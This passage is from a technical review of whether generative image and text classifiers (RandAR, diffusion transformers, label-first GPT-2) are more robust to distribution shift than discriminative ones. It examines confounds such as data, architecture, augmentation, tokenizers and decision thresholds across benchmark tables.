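### Averaging over token orders

Sudakov and colleagues suspected that the weakness of autoregressive classifiers lies in the order of the tokens. Most of these models read an image in raster order, row by row from the top left. RandAR, which they trained on ImageNet, can take the 256 tokens of an image in any order, because a marker before each token gives its position. To classify an image, they

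1. draw K random orders and use the same ones for every label;
2. compute the log-probability of the whole image in each order, given the label;
3. average the K log-probabilities and pick the label with the highest average.

The chain rule holds for any order, so every order should in theory give the same answer. But RandAR is an imperfect model, and Sudakov and colleagues show images that it classifies correctly in some orders and wrongly in others. The evidence for the correct label covered the object's shape more completely with 20 orders than with one, where it came from a few parts of the object.

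Averaging the log-probabilities from different orders works better than averaging the probabilities and then taking the logarithm. With 20 orders, the first method classified 81.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly and the second 76.0%. Suppose that two orders give an image log-probabilities of −1,000 and −1,010. The first method gives −1,005, and both orders contribute equally. The second gives about −1,000.7, and the less probable order hardly counts because its probability is some 22,000 times smaller. Sudakov and colleagues think the first method works better because it matches RandAR's training objective.

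The following table compares the largest RandAR, using 20 orders, with a diffusion transformer of similar size that was also trained on ImageNet. The diffusion classifier used 250 noise levels.

| Test images | RandAR-XL (%) | DiT-XL, diffusion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.3 | 77.2 |
| Renditions | 53.0 | 40.2 |
| Sketches | 45.9 | 36.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 65.2 | 50.5 |
| JPEG compression | 75.1 | 66.1 |
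| ImageNet-A | 23.3 | 15.3 |
| ObjectNet (objects from unusual viewpoints) | 39.7 | 32.1 |

RandAR outperforms the diffusion classifier on every test set, and its lead is larger on every shifted test set than on ordinary photographs. The lead is nine points on sketches, the images on which Chen and colleagues based their case for denoising.

The XL model did see some noise in training. Sudakov and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the compressed images before turning them into tokens, so that the model would learn to ignore changes that nobody can see. To measure the effect, they also trained a smaller RandAR without noise:

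| L-size model | ImageNet (%) | Renditions (%) | Sketches (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT, diffusion | 77.1 | 39.3 | 36.1 | 13.3 |
| RandAR, no noise, 20 orders | 76.9 | 46.9 | 40.9 | 14.6 |
| RandAR, with noise, 20 orders | 78.0 | 46.3 | 40.6 | 14.5 |
| RandAR, no noise, 1 random order | 67.0 | 35.1 | 28.9 | 11.0 |
| RandAR, raster order | 70.1 | 35.1 | 30.1 | 17.4 |

The first two rows are the best evidence in either paper that robustness does not require Gaussian noise. The two models are equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but the one without noise is 7.6 points better on renditions and 4.8 points better on sketches. Adding noise to RandAR's training improved accuracy on ordinary photographs by about a point and barely changed the other scores.

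This ablation used weak noise, so it cannot show what the heavy noise of diffusion training would do. Sudakov and colleagues also left the Gaussian noise test out of the ablation, so RandAR-XL's lead of almost 15 points on noisy images could come partly from its noisy training.

### Classifiers with the same ordinary accuracy

RandAR-XL's advantage over DiT-XL is partly just better classification, since it starts four points ahead on ordinary photographs. Sudakov and colleagues tested enough models to allow a fairer comparison among those that score about 70% on ImageNet:

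| Classifier | Learns by denoising | ImageNet (%) | Renditions (%) | Sketches (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | no | 70.6 | 33.1 | 21.2 | 1.2 |
| SiT-XL, flow matching | yes | 69.7 | 25.7 | 22.3 | 10.4 |
| A-VARC+, L size | no | 71.7 | 27.7 | 17.5 | 7.2 |
| RandAR-L, raster order | no | 70.1 | 35.1 | 30.1 | 17.4 |
| RandAR-B, 20 orders | no | 70.8 | 35.4 | 30.5 | 5.8 |

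Denoising does not predict which of these classifiers is robust. SiT learns by removing noise, but it does worse than ResNet-18 on renditions and about the same on sketches. RandAR in raster order does not denoise, and it beats ResNet-18 by nine points on sketches. The two models were trained differently, because Sudakov and colleagues trained RandAR themselves with random cropping but used the published SiT model. They report that random cropping noticeably improved their diffusion transformer's classification, so the lack of it may partly explain why SiT did worse.

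The table also confirms Chen and colleagues' finding that their classifier, A-VARC+, does worse than ResNet-18 on sketches. Their conclusion was too broad, because another autoregressive model with the same ordinary accuracy scores 30.1% on sketches, compared with 17.5% for A-VARC+. Poor accuracy on sketches is a weakness of VAR rather than of classifiers without denoising in general.

RandAR in raster order directly supports the generative objective as an explanation for robustness, because it uses neither heavy noise nor averaging over orders. But RandAR is a transformer and ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, so the objective is not the only difference between them.

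The last two rows make the effect of token order less clear. RandAR-B, a smaller model averaged over 20 orders, matches the larger raster model almost exactly on ordinary photographs, renditions and sketches, but does much worse on ImageNet-A. Averaging over orders greatly improves a model of a given size, but much of that improvement may be better classification in general.

### Random orders as masking

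RandAR uses no heavy Gaussian noise, but its classification score is closely related to that of masked diffusion, which corrupts an image by deleting random tokens and trains a network to restore them. Sudakov and colleagues prove that averaging RandAR's log-probability over all token orders gives the evidence lower bound of masked diffusion, up to a constant factor.

An image with only two tokens, A and B, shows why. There are two orders, and leaving out the label, their log-probabilities are

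log p(A) + log p(B|A)  and  log p(B) + log p(A|B)

Their average can be regrouped by how much of the image the model sees:

½ [log p(A) + log p(B)] + ½ [log p(B|A) + log p(A|B)]

The first bracket contains the predictions made with both tokens hidden, and the second contains those made with one hidden. With 256 tokens, the same regrouping gives an average over every number of hidden tokens and every choice of which tokens to hide. RandAR therefore scores a label by how well it helps restore missing parts of the image, much as a diffusion classifier scores a label by how well it helps remove noise.

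Random-order scoring and masked-diffusion scoring agree only with unlimited averaging. One pass in a random order makes a prediction at each of the 256 stages between an empty and a nearly complete image, whereas one pass of masked diffusion covers a single stage. RandAR-B reached 70.8% on ImageNet after 20 passes when scored in random orders, compared with 66.2% after 20 passes and 70.1% after 60 when scored as masked diffusion.

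Masked models compare well with Gaussian diffusion even under the less efficient scoring. MaskGIT-B scored lower than DiT-B on ImageNet (60.5% against 65.4%), but higher on renditions (31.5% against 28.0%) and slightly higher on sketches (23.4% against 21.6%). The original MaskGIT weights were unavailable, so Sudakov and colleagues used a public reproduction.

### Does hiding part of the image matter more than noise?

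The connection suggests that a generative classifier may become robust when it judges each label on many versions of the image, each partly hidden by either noise or masking. This hypothesis could reconcile the two papers, but neither group tested it.

Some of RandAR's behaviour fits the idea. When Sudakov and colleagues measured how well each token's prediction identifies the label, accuracy rose until about 70 of the 256 tokens were visible and then declined. They suggest that 70 tokens show only the rough content of the image, so predicting the details depends on the label, while later tokens can be predicted from their neighbours. Similarly, the middle noise levels are the most informative in diffusion classifiers.

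The hypothesis could also explain why fixed token orders hurt classification. In raster order, the tokens above and to the left of the next one are almost always visible. In a random order with 70 tokens visible, a given neighbour is visible only about 27% of the time. A larger raster model gets better at continuing a pattern from neighbouring tokens, so it may rely less on the label. The ImageNet accuracy of LlamaGen, a raster model, fell from 64.0% to 55.9% when its size increased from L to XL, even though it generated better images. The accuracy of RandAR with random orders rose from 78.0% to 81.3%.

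An older experiment suggests that how an image is scored matters, as well as how the model is trained. Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, trained a denoising model on CIFAR-10 and computed log p(x|y) by following the image along a smooth, reversible path to pure noise. The image gradually comes to look like noise, but the procedure removes no information, since the original can be recovered exactly from any point on the path.

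| Classifier | Clean images (%) | All corruptions (%) | Corruptions other than noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising model, likelihood score | 95.0 | 76.2 | 75.7 |
| Discriminative WideResNet | 95.4 | 74.4 | 80.2 |

The denoising model's small overall advantage comes entirely from noisy images. If the 15 usual types of corruption count equally, its accuracy on noisy images works out to about 78%, compared with 51% for the discriminative network. It does worse than that network on the other corruptions, so denoising in training did not make it robust in general. The hypothesis predicts this result for a score that hides none of the image, but the images were only 32 × 32 pixels, and Zimmermann and colleagues did not score the same model by its denoising error.

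Other results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. VAR, which predicts fine detail from a coarse version of the image, and SiT, which hides information with noise, both work with hidden information, but neither is robust. VAR's score may depend too much on the finest grids, where little remains hidden, and Sudakov and colleagues think that SiT might improve with different weights. These explanations are plausible, but needing a separate one for each exception weakens the hypothesis. Conversely, RandAR in raster order is fairly robust even though the nearest neighbours are nearly always visible.

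Evidence is mixed on whether discriminative networks gain shape bias by first learning to fill in masked images. *A Unified View of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) reports that this training tends to raise shape bias, even after fine-tuning on ImageNet labels. *Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature* (2022) also found a higher shape bias than in a network trained only on labels. But MAE, a standard masked model, had a lower shape bias than MoCo v3, which learns by comparing altered copies of an image. The masked models also shifted towards texture with longer training, perhaps because they learn to complete shapes first and to reconstruct textures later. All these networks classify complete images by predicting a label, so the results show the effect of masking in training but not in the classification score.

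Two tests would need no new training. The first would classify sketches and cue-conflict images with RandAR, using only the predictions made when a given number of tokens is visible. If hidden information matters, predictions made with most of the image visible should be less robust and less shape-biased than those made with 50 to 80 tokens, even after allowing for their lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. The second would score one diffusion model by its denoising error and by Zimmermann and colleagues' reversible path. If the hypothesis is right, the same weights should be more robust when scored by denoising error.

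A third test would separate the effect of hiding parts of the image from the effect of the generative objective. Researchers could train a discriminative transformer to predict labels from randomly masked images and average its predictions over many masks at test time, as RandAR averages over orders. If this model became as robust as RandAR, masking and averaging would be enough to produce that robustness. Otherwise, RandAR's robustness would depend on predicting the hidden parts of the image.

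## Does the advantage survive matched data and architecture?

Many pairs of classifiers, including RandAR and ResNet-18, differ in more than their training objective. When researchers match the training images and networks more closely, generative classifiers' advantage shrinks on several benchmarks and disappears on some.

### A diffusion classifier trained only on ImageNet

In 2023, Li and colleagues compared DiT-XL, a diffusion transformer trained only on ImageNet, with convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on the same dataset. DiT-XL's high accuracy on ImageNet-A showed that web-scale data cannot be the only source of robustness, although the autoencoder it uses was trained on images from outside ImageNet.

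A revised version of the paper has much higher ImageNet-A scores for the discriminative models. The following table shows accuracies in per cent. All columns except the last come from the published version.

| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A, published | ImageNet-A, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.6 | 63.2 | 35.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.6 | 66.8 | 38.2 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
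| ViT-L/32 | 78.0 | 65.6 | 29.9 | 5.2 | 11.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 80.3 | 68.7 | 36.7 | 7.5 | 16.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 37.8 | 9.4 | 20.8 |
| Diffusion (DiT-XL) | 77.3 | 64.5 | 32.3 | 19.6 | 20.0 |

The scores of the vision transformers more than doubled, while the diffusion classifier's hardly changed. A likely reason is that ImageNet-A contains only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and a classifier scores higher when it chooses among only those 200. Sudakov and colleagues, who treat ImageNet-A as a 200-category test, later reported the same 4.7% for ResNet-101 as the revised figure. If so, the diffusion classifier had probably been choosing among 200 labels from the start, and the published gap was too large.

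The revised scores reduce the diffusion classifier's lead over ViT-L/32, which has about the same ordinary accuracy, from 14 points to 8. ViT-L/32 in turn leads ResNet-101, another discriminative network with a different architecture, by 7 points, which is nearly half of the diffusion classifier's lead over ResNet-101.

The revised version puts the diffusion classifier's effective robustness on ImageNet-A at 15 to 25 points. That range includes the result for a second DiT-XL, which was built for 512 × 512 pixel images and scored 79.1% on ImageNet and 30.2% on ImageNet-A. Input size evidently matters a lot, and standard ResNets and vision transformers receive images of about 224 × 224 pixels.

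The diffusion classifier showed no effective robustness on the other two test sets. On ImageNetV2, it did about as well as its ordinary accuracy would predict. On ObjectNet, it was three points worse than ResNet-50 and six points worse than ResNet-101. ImageNet-A may favour the diffusion classifier because its photographs were chosen from those a ResNet-50 got wrong. A classifier that makes different mistakes from a ResNet-50 has an advantage on such images, even if it makes just as many mistakes overall.

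The advantage also depends on the scoring formula. Replacing the squared denoising error with the absolute error lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 74.9% on ImageNet, but from 20.0% to 9.7% on ImageNet-A. The network and training data were unchanged. Squared error gives more weight to large errors and is also what DiT-XL was trained to minimise, so either property could explain the difference.

### Transformers of similar size

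In March 2026, Sudakov and colleagues compared transformers of similar size on 256 × 256 pixel images. The models' main networks were all trained on ImageNet's standard 1,000 categories. The discriminative models included ViT-L, a vision transformer that learns from labels, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. The published DINOv2 models had been trained on a larger dataset, so the researchers trained new ones, then trained a single linear layer on their features to classify images.

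The table gives accuracies in per cent for the L-size transformers, with two ResNets from the same paper.

| Classifier | ImageNet | Renditions | Gaussian noise | JPEG compression | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.7 | 36.2 | 30.0 | 58.8 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 41.3 | 44.3 | 64.6 | 6.1 |
| ViT-L | 80.3 | 40.9 | 62.0 | 69.4 | 16.6 |
| DINOv2-L | 81.9 | 47.6 | 49.7 | 73.6 | 36.3 |
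| DiT-L, diffusion | 77.1 | 39.3 | 46.7 | 64.2 | 13.3 |

ViT-L beats the diffusion classifier in every column. Its leads of 1.6 points on renditions and 3.3 points on ImageNet-A do not show that it is more robust, because it is also 3.2 points ahead on ordinary photographs. Still, the large advantage that the diffusion classifier had over ResNets on ImageNet-A disappears against ViT-L. On noisy images, ViT-L leads by 15 points, far more than its higher accuracy on ordinary photographs or sampling error could explain.

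Part of the change since 2023 comes from the diffusion model. The DiT-XL that Sudakov and colleagues trained scored 15.3% on ImageNet-A, while the released DiT-XL scored 20.0% in the earlier experiment, although both classified about 77% of ordinary photographs correctly. Sudakov and colleagues had added random cropping to the training, which may have changed which images the model gets wrong.

The diffusion classifier still clearly outperforms convolutional networks on sketches, where DiT-L scored 36.1%, ResNet-152 30.8% and ResNet-101 27.8%. On renditions, it only ties with ResNet-101 and scores two points below ResNet-152.

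### What the vision transformer was trained on

The comparison is fair only if ViT-L had no extra training data. Sudakov and colleagues state that all their baselines were trained on ImageNet's standard 1,000 categories, but they describe this one only as a public ImageNet-pretrained model and link to a general code library. It is most likely the ViT-L/16 documented in PyTorch's *torchvision.models.vit l 16*, which has 304 million parameters, was trained from scratch on 224 × 224 pixel images, and scores 79.7% on the full ImageNet test set. The 80.3% that Sudakov and colleagues measured on 2,000 images is within sampling error of this. The ViT-L/16 in the revised 2023 results also has nearly identical scores, 80.4% on ImageNet and 16.7% on ImageNet-A.

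If this identification is right, the models were trained on the same data but probably with different augmentation. PyTorch describes ViT-L's training as a modified version of a newer recipe, and such recipes usually blend pairs of images, erase patches and apply randomly chosen distortions. The generative transformers had much less augmentation. Li and colleagues point out that DiT-XL's original training used only horizontal flips, and Sudakov and colleagues added random crops. Some of ViT-L's robustness to noise and compression could come from its heavier augmentation.

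It is hard to train a generative classifier with the same augmentation as a discriminative one. Li, Kumar and Pathak note that there is no known way to use Mixup, which blends two training images and their labels, with a generative classifier. A discriminative network can learn to predict "half cat, half dog" for a blend, but a model of p(x|y) trained on blends learns that cat pictures contain faint dogs, which makes it a worse model of cats. A fair test could instead train a discriminative vision transformer with only flips and crops, but that would remove a legitimate advantage.

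The training recipe has a large effect on accuracy. One improved recipe brought a vision transformer larger than ViT-L to 85.2% on ImageNet without extra data, about five percentage points above the best earlier supervised result for that network. ViT-L is therefore not the strongest discriminative model that can be trained on ImageNet alone.

### DINOv2 and the generative transformers

DINOv2-L beats the diffusion classifier in every column of the table, including ImageNet-A, where it scores 36.3% against 13.3%. A model can therefore score high on ImageNet-A without a generative objective or more data than ImageNet provides.

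Like generative models, DINOv2 gets most of its training signal from the images rather than the labels. This may help both learn features that a network trained only to predict labels would ignore. Consistent with this, SiT-XL, the flow-matching model, improved from 69.7% to 73.3% on ImageNet and from 10.4% to 16.9% on ImageNet-A when its training also aligned its features with those of a self-supervised network. However, that network may have introduced outside data, and a different way of using such features cut SiT-XL's ordinary accuracy to 45.1%.

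RandAR, the autoregressive model that averages over random token orders, competes with DINOv2 at the largest size:

| XL-size model | RandAR (%) | DINOv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.3 | 82.7 |
| Renditions | 53.0 | 48.6 |
| Sketches | 45.9 | 35.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 65.2 | 50.0 |
| JPEG compression | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 23.3 | 34.5 |
| ObjectNet | 39.7 | 45.5 |

RandAR does better on drawings, paintings and noisy photographs, while DINOv2 does better on unaltered photographs of difficult scenes. Neither is more robust in general. An average over these test sets would hide this pattern and would depend on how many sets of each kind it included.

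RandAR's lead on renditions also depends on model size. RandAR-L scored 46.3%, slightly below DINOv2's 47.6%. It still beat ViT-L by more than five points on renditions, even though ViT-L was two points better on ordinary photographs. RandAR-L therefore has effective robustness relative to a discriminative transformer of similar size, which is the best evidence in these results that a generative advantage can survive matched data and architecture. The advantage does not extend to ImageNet-A, where RandAR-L scored 14.5% and ViT-L 16.6%.

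### Repeating the benchmarks with transformers

ImageNet models may have learned few strong shortcuts, so Sudakov and colleagues also repeated three of the image benchmarks on which Li, Kumar and Pathak had found that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts. They replaced the ResNets with vision transformers and the diffusion U-Net with DiT, and trained all the models from scratch. They did not repeat Waterbirds, where the original gap was largest.

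The table shows shifted accuracies in per cent, measured as in the original experiment. The first two columns contain the original results.

| Benchmark | ResNet (original) | Diffusion U-Net (original) | ViT-L | DiT-L, diffusion | RandAR-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 50.5 | 69.4 | 35.9 | 59.6 | 63.9 |
| FMoW | 27.5 | 35.8 | 14.0 | 27.4 | 27.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 78.3 | 90.8 | 53.8 | 52.5 | 76.3 |

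The generative classifier keeps its advantage on CelebA. DiT-L leads ViT-L by almost 24 points in worst-group accuracy, although ViT-L is more accurate overall, at 93.9% against 90.4%. Two methods for improving ViT-L did not close the gap. Giving both hair colours equal weight in training raised its worst-group accuracy to 45.3%, and σ-stitching, a loss function designed to counter shortcut learning under the usual loss, raised it to 41.9%. Among the smaller B-size models, DiT reaches 60.1% on the worst group, compared with 46.1% for the best discriminative method.

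On FMoW, DiT-L's worst-region accuracy is about twice ViT-L's, but so is its ordinary accuracy, at 58.4% against 30.4%. Both models keep about 47% of their ordinary accuracy in the worst region. DiT-L is much better at classifying satellite images when trained on about 77,000 of them, but there is no sign that it is more robust to the shift.

The vision transformer is a weak baseline here. Transformers usually need more images or heavier augmentation than convolutional networks to learn well. On FMoW, ViT-L's worst-region accuracy is only half the original ResNet's 27.5%, which is nearly the same as DiT-L's. On CelebA, a ResNet trained with balanced classes reached 68.9% in the original experiment, more than either generative transformer in the repetition. These comparisons are rough because the two papers trained their models differently, but they show that matching the architecture can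 favour generative classifiers if the shared architecture suits generative training better.

### Why the gain on Camelyon17 disappeared

The original diffusion classifier beat the ResNet by 12.5 points on Camelyon17 tissue images from a new hospital. In the repeat experiment, DiT-L scored slightly below ViT-L. DiT-L classified 99.5% of the images from the training hospitals correctly but only 52.5% of those from the new hospital, which is barely better than guessing because the dataset has only two labels, tumour and normal.

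A generative classifier can fail this badly because its score adds the evidence from the tissue's staining to the evidence from the cells, much as it adds the background to the bird in Waterbirds. Hospitals stain their slides differently. If the new hospital's colours resemble those of tumour images in the training data, the staining counts towards "tumour" in nearly every image. If it also outweighs the evidence from the cells, the classifier labels everything as a tumour and is right about half the time. Counting how often DiT-L gives each answer would show whether this happened. A discriminative network can make the same mistake, and ViT-L does no better here.

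The architecture probably explains part of the difference from the original result. The U-Net is largely convolutional, and both the generative and discriminative classifiers did much worse after the switch to transformers. But RandAR is also a transformer, and it reached 76.3% at size L and 78.3% at size B. Its tokenizer may remove small differences in colour, but no experiment has tested this. RandAR's better score only matches that of the standard ResNet in the original experiment.

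Chance may explain another part. Li, Kumar and Pathak described their Camelyon17 results as noisy. Sudakov and colleagues averaged the discriminative baselines over three training runs but mention no repeated runs for the generative models, so a single unlucky run could have produced DiT-L's score. But the B-size DiT also did poorly, scoring 58.6% against the vision transformer's 58.1%.

The rule for choosing a model makes such accidents more likely. Both papers kept the checkpoint, or saved state of the network, that did best on validation images from the training distribution. This rule is sensible when the shift is unknown, but it works poorly when almost every checkpoint classifies those images nearly perfectly. DiT-B and RandAR-B both classified 99.2% of the images from the training hospitals correctly, yet RandAR-B was almost 20 percentage points more accurate on images from the new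 hospital. Publishing the accuracy of every checkpoint, for several runs of each model, would show how much of the original gain was luck.

Size and training time could also matter. In the original experiment, a smaller diffusion model did significantly better on the new hospital than one 5.5 times as large. Li, Kumar and Pathak interpret this as overfitting. In the repetition, the B-size versions of DiT, RandAR and the standard vision transformer all beat their L-size versions on the new hospital. DiT also trained for twice as many steps as RandAR (300,000 versus 150,000).

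Changing the discriminative loss helped more than switching to diffusion. With σ-stitching, the L-size vision transformer scored 67.7% on the new hospital, 15 points above DiT-L. On this benchmark, a network can become less dependent on the training hospitals without learning to model the images.

### Model size

The original diffusion U-Net had about 15 times as many parameters as a ResNet-50. Li, Kumar and Pathak confidently concluded that size did not explain its advantage, because larger ResNets did no better on Camelyon17 or Waterbirds. On FMoW, only the increase from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 helped.

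Their tests cover only a small part of the gap in size, since ResNet-152 has about 60 million parameters, less than a sixth as many as the U-Net. Repeating the tests with transformers extends the range considerably. Extra parameters do little for a discriminative classifier on these small datasets. Going from the B-size to the L-size vision transformer raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by less than two points and worst-region accuracy on FMoW by 0.3 points, and it lowered accuracy on Camelyon17.

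On ImageNet, extra layers help much more. In Sudakov and colleagues' results, going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 raises ordinary accuracy by only 0.6 points, but raises accuracy on sketches by 4.8 points, on renditions by 5.1 and on noisy images by 14.3. A deeper discriminative network can therefore gain effective robustness without a generative objective. On sketches, DiT-L leads ResNet-50 by ten points but ResNet-152 by only five, so comparing it only with ResNet-50, the usual baseline, would make the effect of the objective look twice as large.

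### Compressed images and pretrained encoders

Sudakov and colleagues matched the image size and the number of tokens, but not what the tokens contain. ViT-L and DINOv2 receive patches of pixels, while DiT receives latents from a pretrained autoencoder and RandAR codebook entries from a pretrained tokenizer. The original diffusion classifier beat the ResNets even without a pretrained autoencoder, but the form of the input can still affect robustness.

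Sudakov and colleagues trained RandAR-L with two tokenizers, one from MaskGIT with 1,024 codebook entries and one from LlamaGen with 16,384. Neither version used noise augmentation.

| Classifier | ImageNet (%) | Renditions (%) | Sketches (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAR-L, MaskGIT tokenizer | 78.0 | 44.8 | 37.9 | 10.1 |
| RandAR-L, LlamaGen tokenizer | 76.9 | 46.9 | 40.9 | 14.6 |
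| DiT-L, diffusion | 77.1 | 39.3 | 36.1 | 13.3 |

The MaskGIT tokenizer makes RandAR more accurate on ordinary photographs but less accurate on every shifted test set. RandAR's lead over the diffusion classifier on sketches shrinks from 4.8 points to 1.8, and it falls behind on ImageNet-A, where it had a small lead. Only its lead on renditions is large with both tokenizers, so the renditions are better evidence about robustness without denoising than the sketches are.

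It is also unclear which tokenizer the repeated benchmarks used. The paper's main text names MaskGIT's, while the appendix names LlamaGen's with noise augmentation. The choice of tokenizer could matter if small differences in colour misled DiT on Camelyon17.

Without any new training, researchers could test whether compression by itself makes a classifier more robust. They would pass the test images through DiT's autoencoder or RandAR's tokenizer, turn the result back into pixels, and give these reconstructions to the existing ViT-L. If ViT-L classified the reconstructed sketches and renditions more accurately than the originals, some of the generative models' accuracy on them would probably come from compression, and if it classified them less accurately, the generative models would be doing well despite compression.

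### Computation per image

A vision transformer classifies an image in one pass, whereas a generative classifier needs at least one pass per label. On CelebA, which has two labels, Li, Kumar and Pathak used 100 noise draws per label, or 200 passes. On FMoW, which has 62 categories, they used 100 draws per category and another 400 for each of the five best, for a total of 8,200 passes.

Most of this computation goes into additional draws, which only reduce random error in the estimate of each label's average error and don't act like an ensemble of different classifiers. A vision transformer's output has no such random error. In Sudakov and colleagues' tests, doubling the number of noise levels from 100 to 200 raised DiT-XL's ImageNet accuracy only from 76.5% to 76.8%. Using four noise draws instead of two at each of 50 levels raised accuracy from 74.8% to 74.9%.

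Covering more noise levels does help, however, and each level shows the network a different version of the image. Using more token orders helps RandAR too, and each order also presents the image differently. RandAR-XL reached 78.1% with four orders, already more than DiT-XL with 200 noise levels, and 81.5% with 20. To make the comparison more equal, an experiment could average a vision transformer's predictions over many altered copies of each test image. Such averaging made a standard ResNet-50 much more accurate on corrupted photographs in Sastry and colleagues' experiments, but it was not used for ViT-L or DINOv2 here.

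Sudakov and colleagues suggest distillation as a way to reduce the computation generative classifiers need. A discriminative network would learn to reproduce the generative classifier's predictions and would then need only one pass per image. Distillation would also help explain the robustness. If the discriminative network classified renditions as well as RandAR does, a robust classifier would need neither repeated passes nor a model of p(x|y) at test time, and the generative objective would matter mainly as a source of better training targets.

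## What changes when only the training objective changes?

RandAR and ViT-L are the closest match so far between a generative and a discriminative image classifier, but their inputs and augmentation still differed. Two experiments kept the network and the training data the same and changed only what the network learned to predict. Li, Kumar and Pathak ran one on text, and Chang Ortega and colleagues ran the other on images.

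### Moving the label from the end to the beginning

An autoregressive transformer predicts each token from the tokens before it, so the position of the label determines which probability the network learns. Li, Kumar and Pathak used this fact to detect toxic comments in CivilComments. When the label y follows the comment x, the network estimates p(x) by predicting the words and p(y|x) by predicting the label. When the label comes first, the network estimates p(x|y) by predicting the words.

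The models in the first three rows of the table have the same transformer architecture and number of parameters. The last two rows come from an encoder, a transformer in which every token can use the words on both sides of it. Each group combines a label with an identity that the comments mention, such as Muslim or female.

| Network | Training objective | Overall accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
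|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | p(y\|x) | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| Autoregressive, label last | p(x) and p(y\|x) | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| Autoregressive, label first | p(x\|y) | 79.8 | 61.4 |
| Encoder | p(y\|x) | 90.6 | 53.3 |
| Encoder, classes balanced in training | p(y\|x) | 90.1 | 58.1 |

Putting the label first raises worst-group accuracy by 26 points. Neither noise nor web-scale data can explain this gain, because every network was trained from scratch on the comments alone, without Gaussian noise.

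The second row matters for the theory. As Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative or Discriminative?*, the joint probability of text and label splits in two ways:

log p(x) + log p(y|x) = log p(x, y) = log p(y) + log p(x|y)

A label-last model also has to predict every word, but its worst-group accuracy is no better than the purely discriminative model's. Having to learn everything in the input is evidently not enough. The word predictions also have to depend on the label, which they can't do when the label comes last. Once a label-last model can predict the label from a shortcut, further training mostly improves its model of English. Li, Kumar and Pathak therefore reject the idea that generative training helps by teaching better features in general.

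The 26-point gain is partly due to a weak baseline. The encoder reaches 53.3%, or 58.1% with balanced classes. It has 67 million parameters, compared with 42 million for the generative model in the main comparison. The generative classifier therefore leads the best discriminative result by only 3.3 points, and its overall accuracy is ten points lower.

### Could a shifted threshold explain the gain?

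The label-first model may simply call more comments toxic. About 11.4% of the comments are toxic, so a classifier that never answers "toxic" is right 88.6% of the time, while the label-first model is right only 79.8% of the time. If it catches at least 61.4% of the toxic comments, it must wrongly flag about a fifth of the non-toxic ones. The label-last model can wrongly flag at most a tenth of the non-toxic comments.

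The hardest groups usually consist of toxic comments. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), the benchmark collection that includes this version of CivilComments, reports lower accuracy on toxic comments than on non-toxic ones. A classifier that predicts "toxic" more often can therefore improve its worst-group accuracy without getting any better at telling toxic comments from non-toxic ones.

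The generative scoring rule pushes in this direction. Li, Kumar and Pathak describe choosing the label that makes the text most probable, without multiplying by the prior p(y). That amounts to assuming that half of all comments are toxic. Suppose a comment is three times as probable under "toxic" as under "non-toxic". The generative rule calls it toxic, but with the true frequencies its probability of being toxic is only

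3 × 0.114 / (3 × 0.114 + 0.886) ≈ 28%

so a well-calibrated discriminative classifier calls it non-toxic. Dropping the prior has the same effect as lowering the threshold for "toxic" from 50% to 11.4%. The paper's general algorithm does include p(y), so it is not certain that the text experiment left it out.

Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, changed a trained classifier's threshold without changing the network, by multiplying its score for each label by a constant before picking the highest. On CivilComments, this raised the worst-group accuracy of an encoder with the same architecture as Li, Kumar and Pathak's from 54.5% to 65.5%, four points above the generative classifier. The comparison favours the encoder because Seo and Han chose the constants using validation comments with known groups, which Li, Kumar and Pathak deliberately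 avoided.

On CelebA, where blond people are the rarer class, rescaling the scores of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet raised its worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 82.8%. Some of the generative classifiers' advantage on CelebA could therefore also come from where they set the threshold between the two labels.

A missing prior may not account for the whole effect. Omitting the prior changes the difference between the two log-probabilities by log(0.886/0.114) ≈ 2.05, but an average difference of about 0.02 per token would cancel that in a 100-token comment. The label-first model could also flag too many comments because it models toxic language poorly.

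Li, Kumar and Pathak's finding of effective robustness on CivilComments could be a threshold effect. The discriminative models in that comparison used their ordinary thresholds. Lowering a discriminative model's threshold would also reduce its overall accuracy while raising its worst-group accuracy, and make it look unusually robust. Comparing the two kinds of model across all thresholds would show whether the generative classifier is better or just labels more comments "toxic".

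### The same experiment with the opposite result

In 2026, Kasa and colleagues replied to Li, Kumar and Pathak with their own experiments on CivilComments. They trained GPT-2 both with the label first and with the label last, and those two versions differ only in the objective. They present the experiments as a comparison of GPT-2 with BERT, an encoder, but those two models differ in architecture. Each cell gives overall accuracy and then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

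| Model | 3 million parameters | 30 million | 120 million | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, label first, p(x\|y) | 88.6 / 0.0 | 89.7 / 27.1 | 90.0 / 36.7 | 88.3 / 32.8 |
| GPT-2, label last, p(x) and p(y\|x) | 89.3 / 3.8 | 91.6 / 52.9 | 92.1 / 54.0 | 92.5 / 40.6 |
| BERT, p(y\|x) | 91.6 / 38.1 | 91.7 / 43.3 | 91.9 / 42.2 | 93.0 / 44.8 |

Putting the label first now lowers worst-group accuracy at every size, by up to 26 points. Kasa and colleagues conclude that generative classifiers are not inherently protected against shortcuts.

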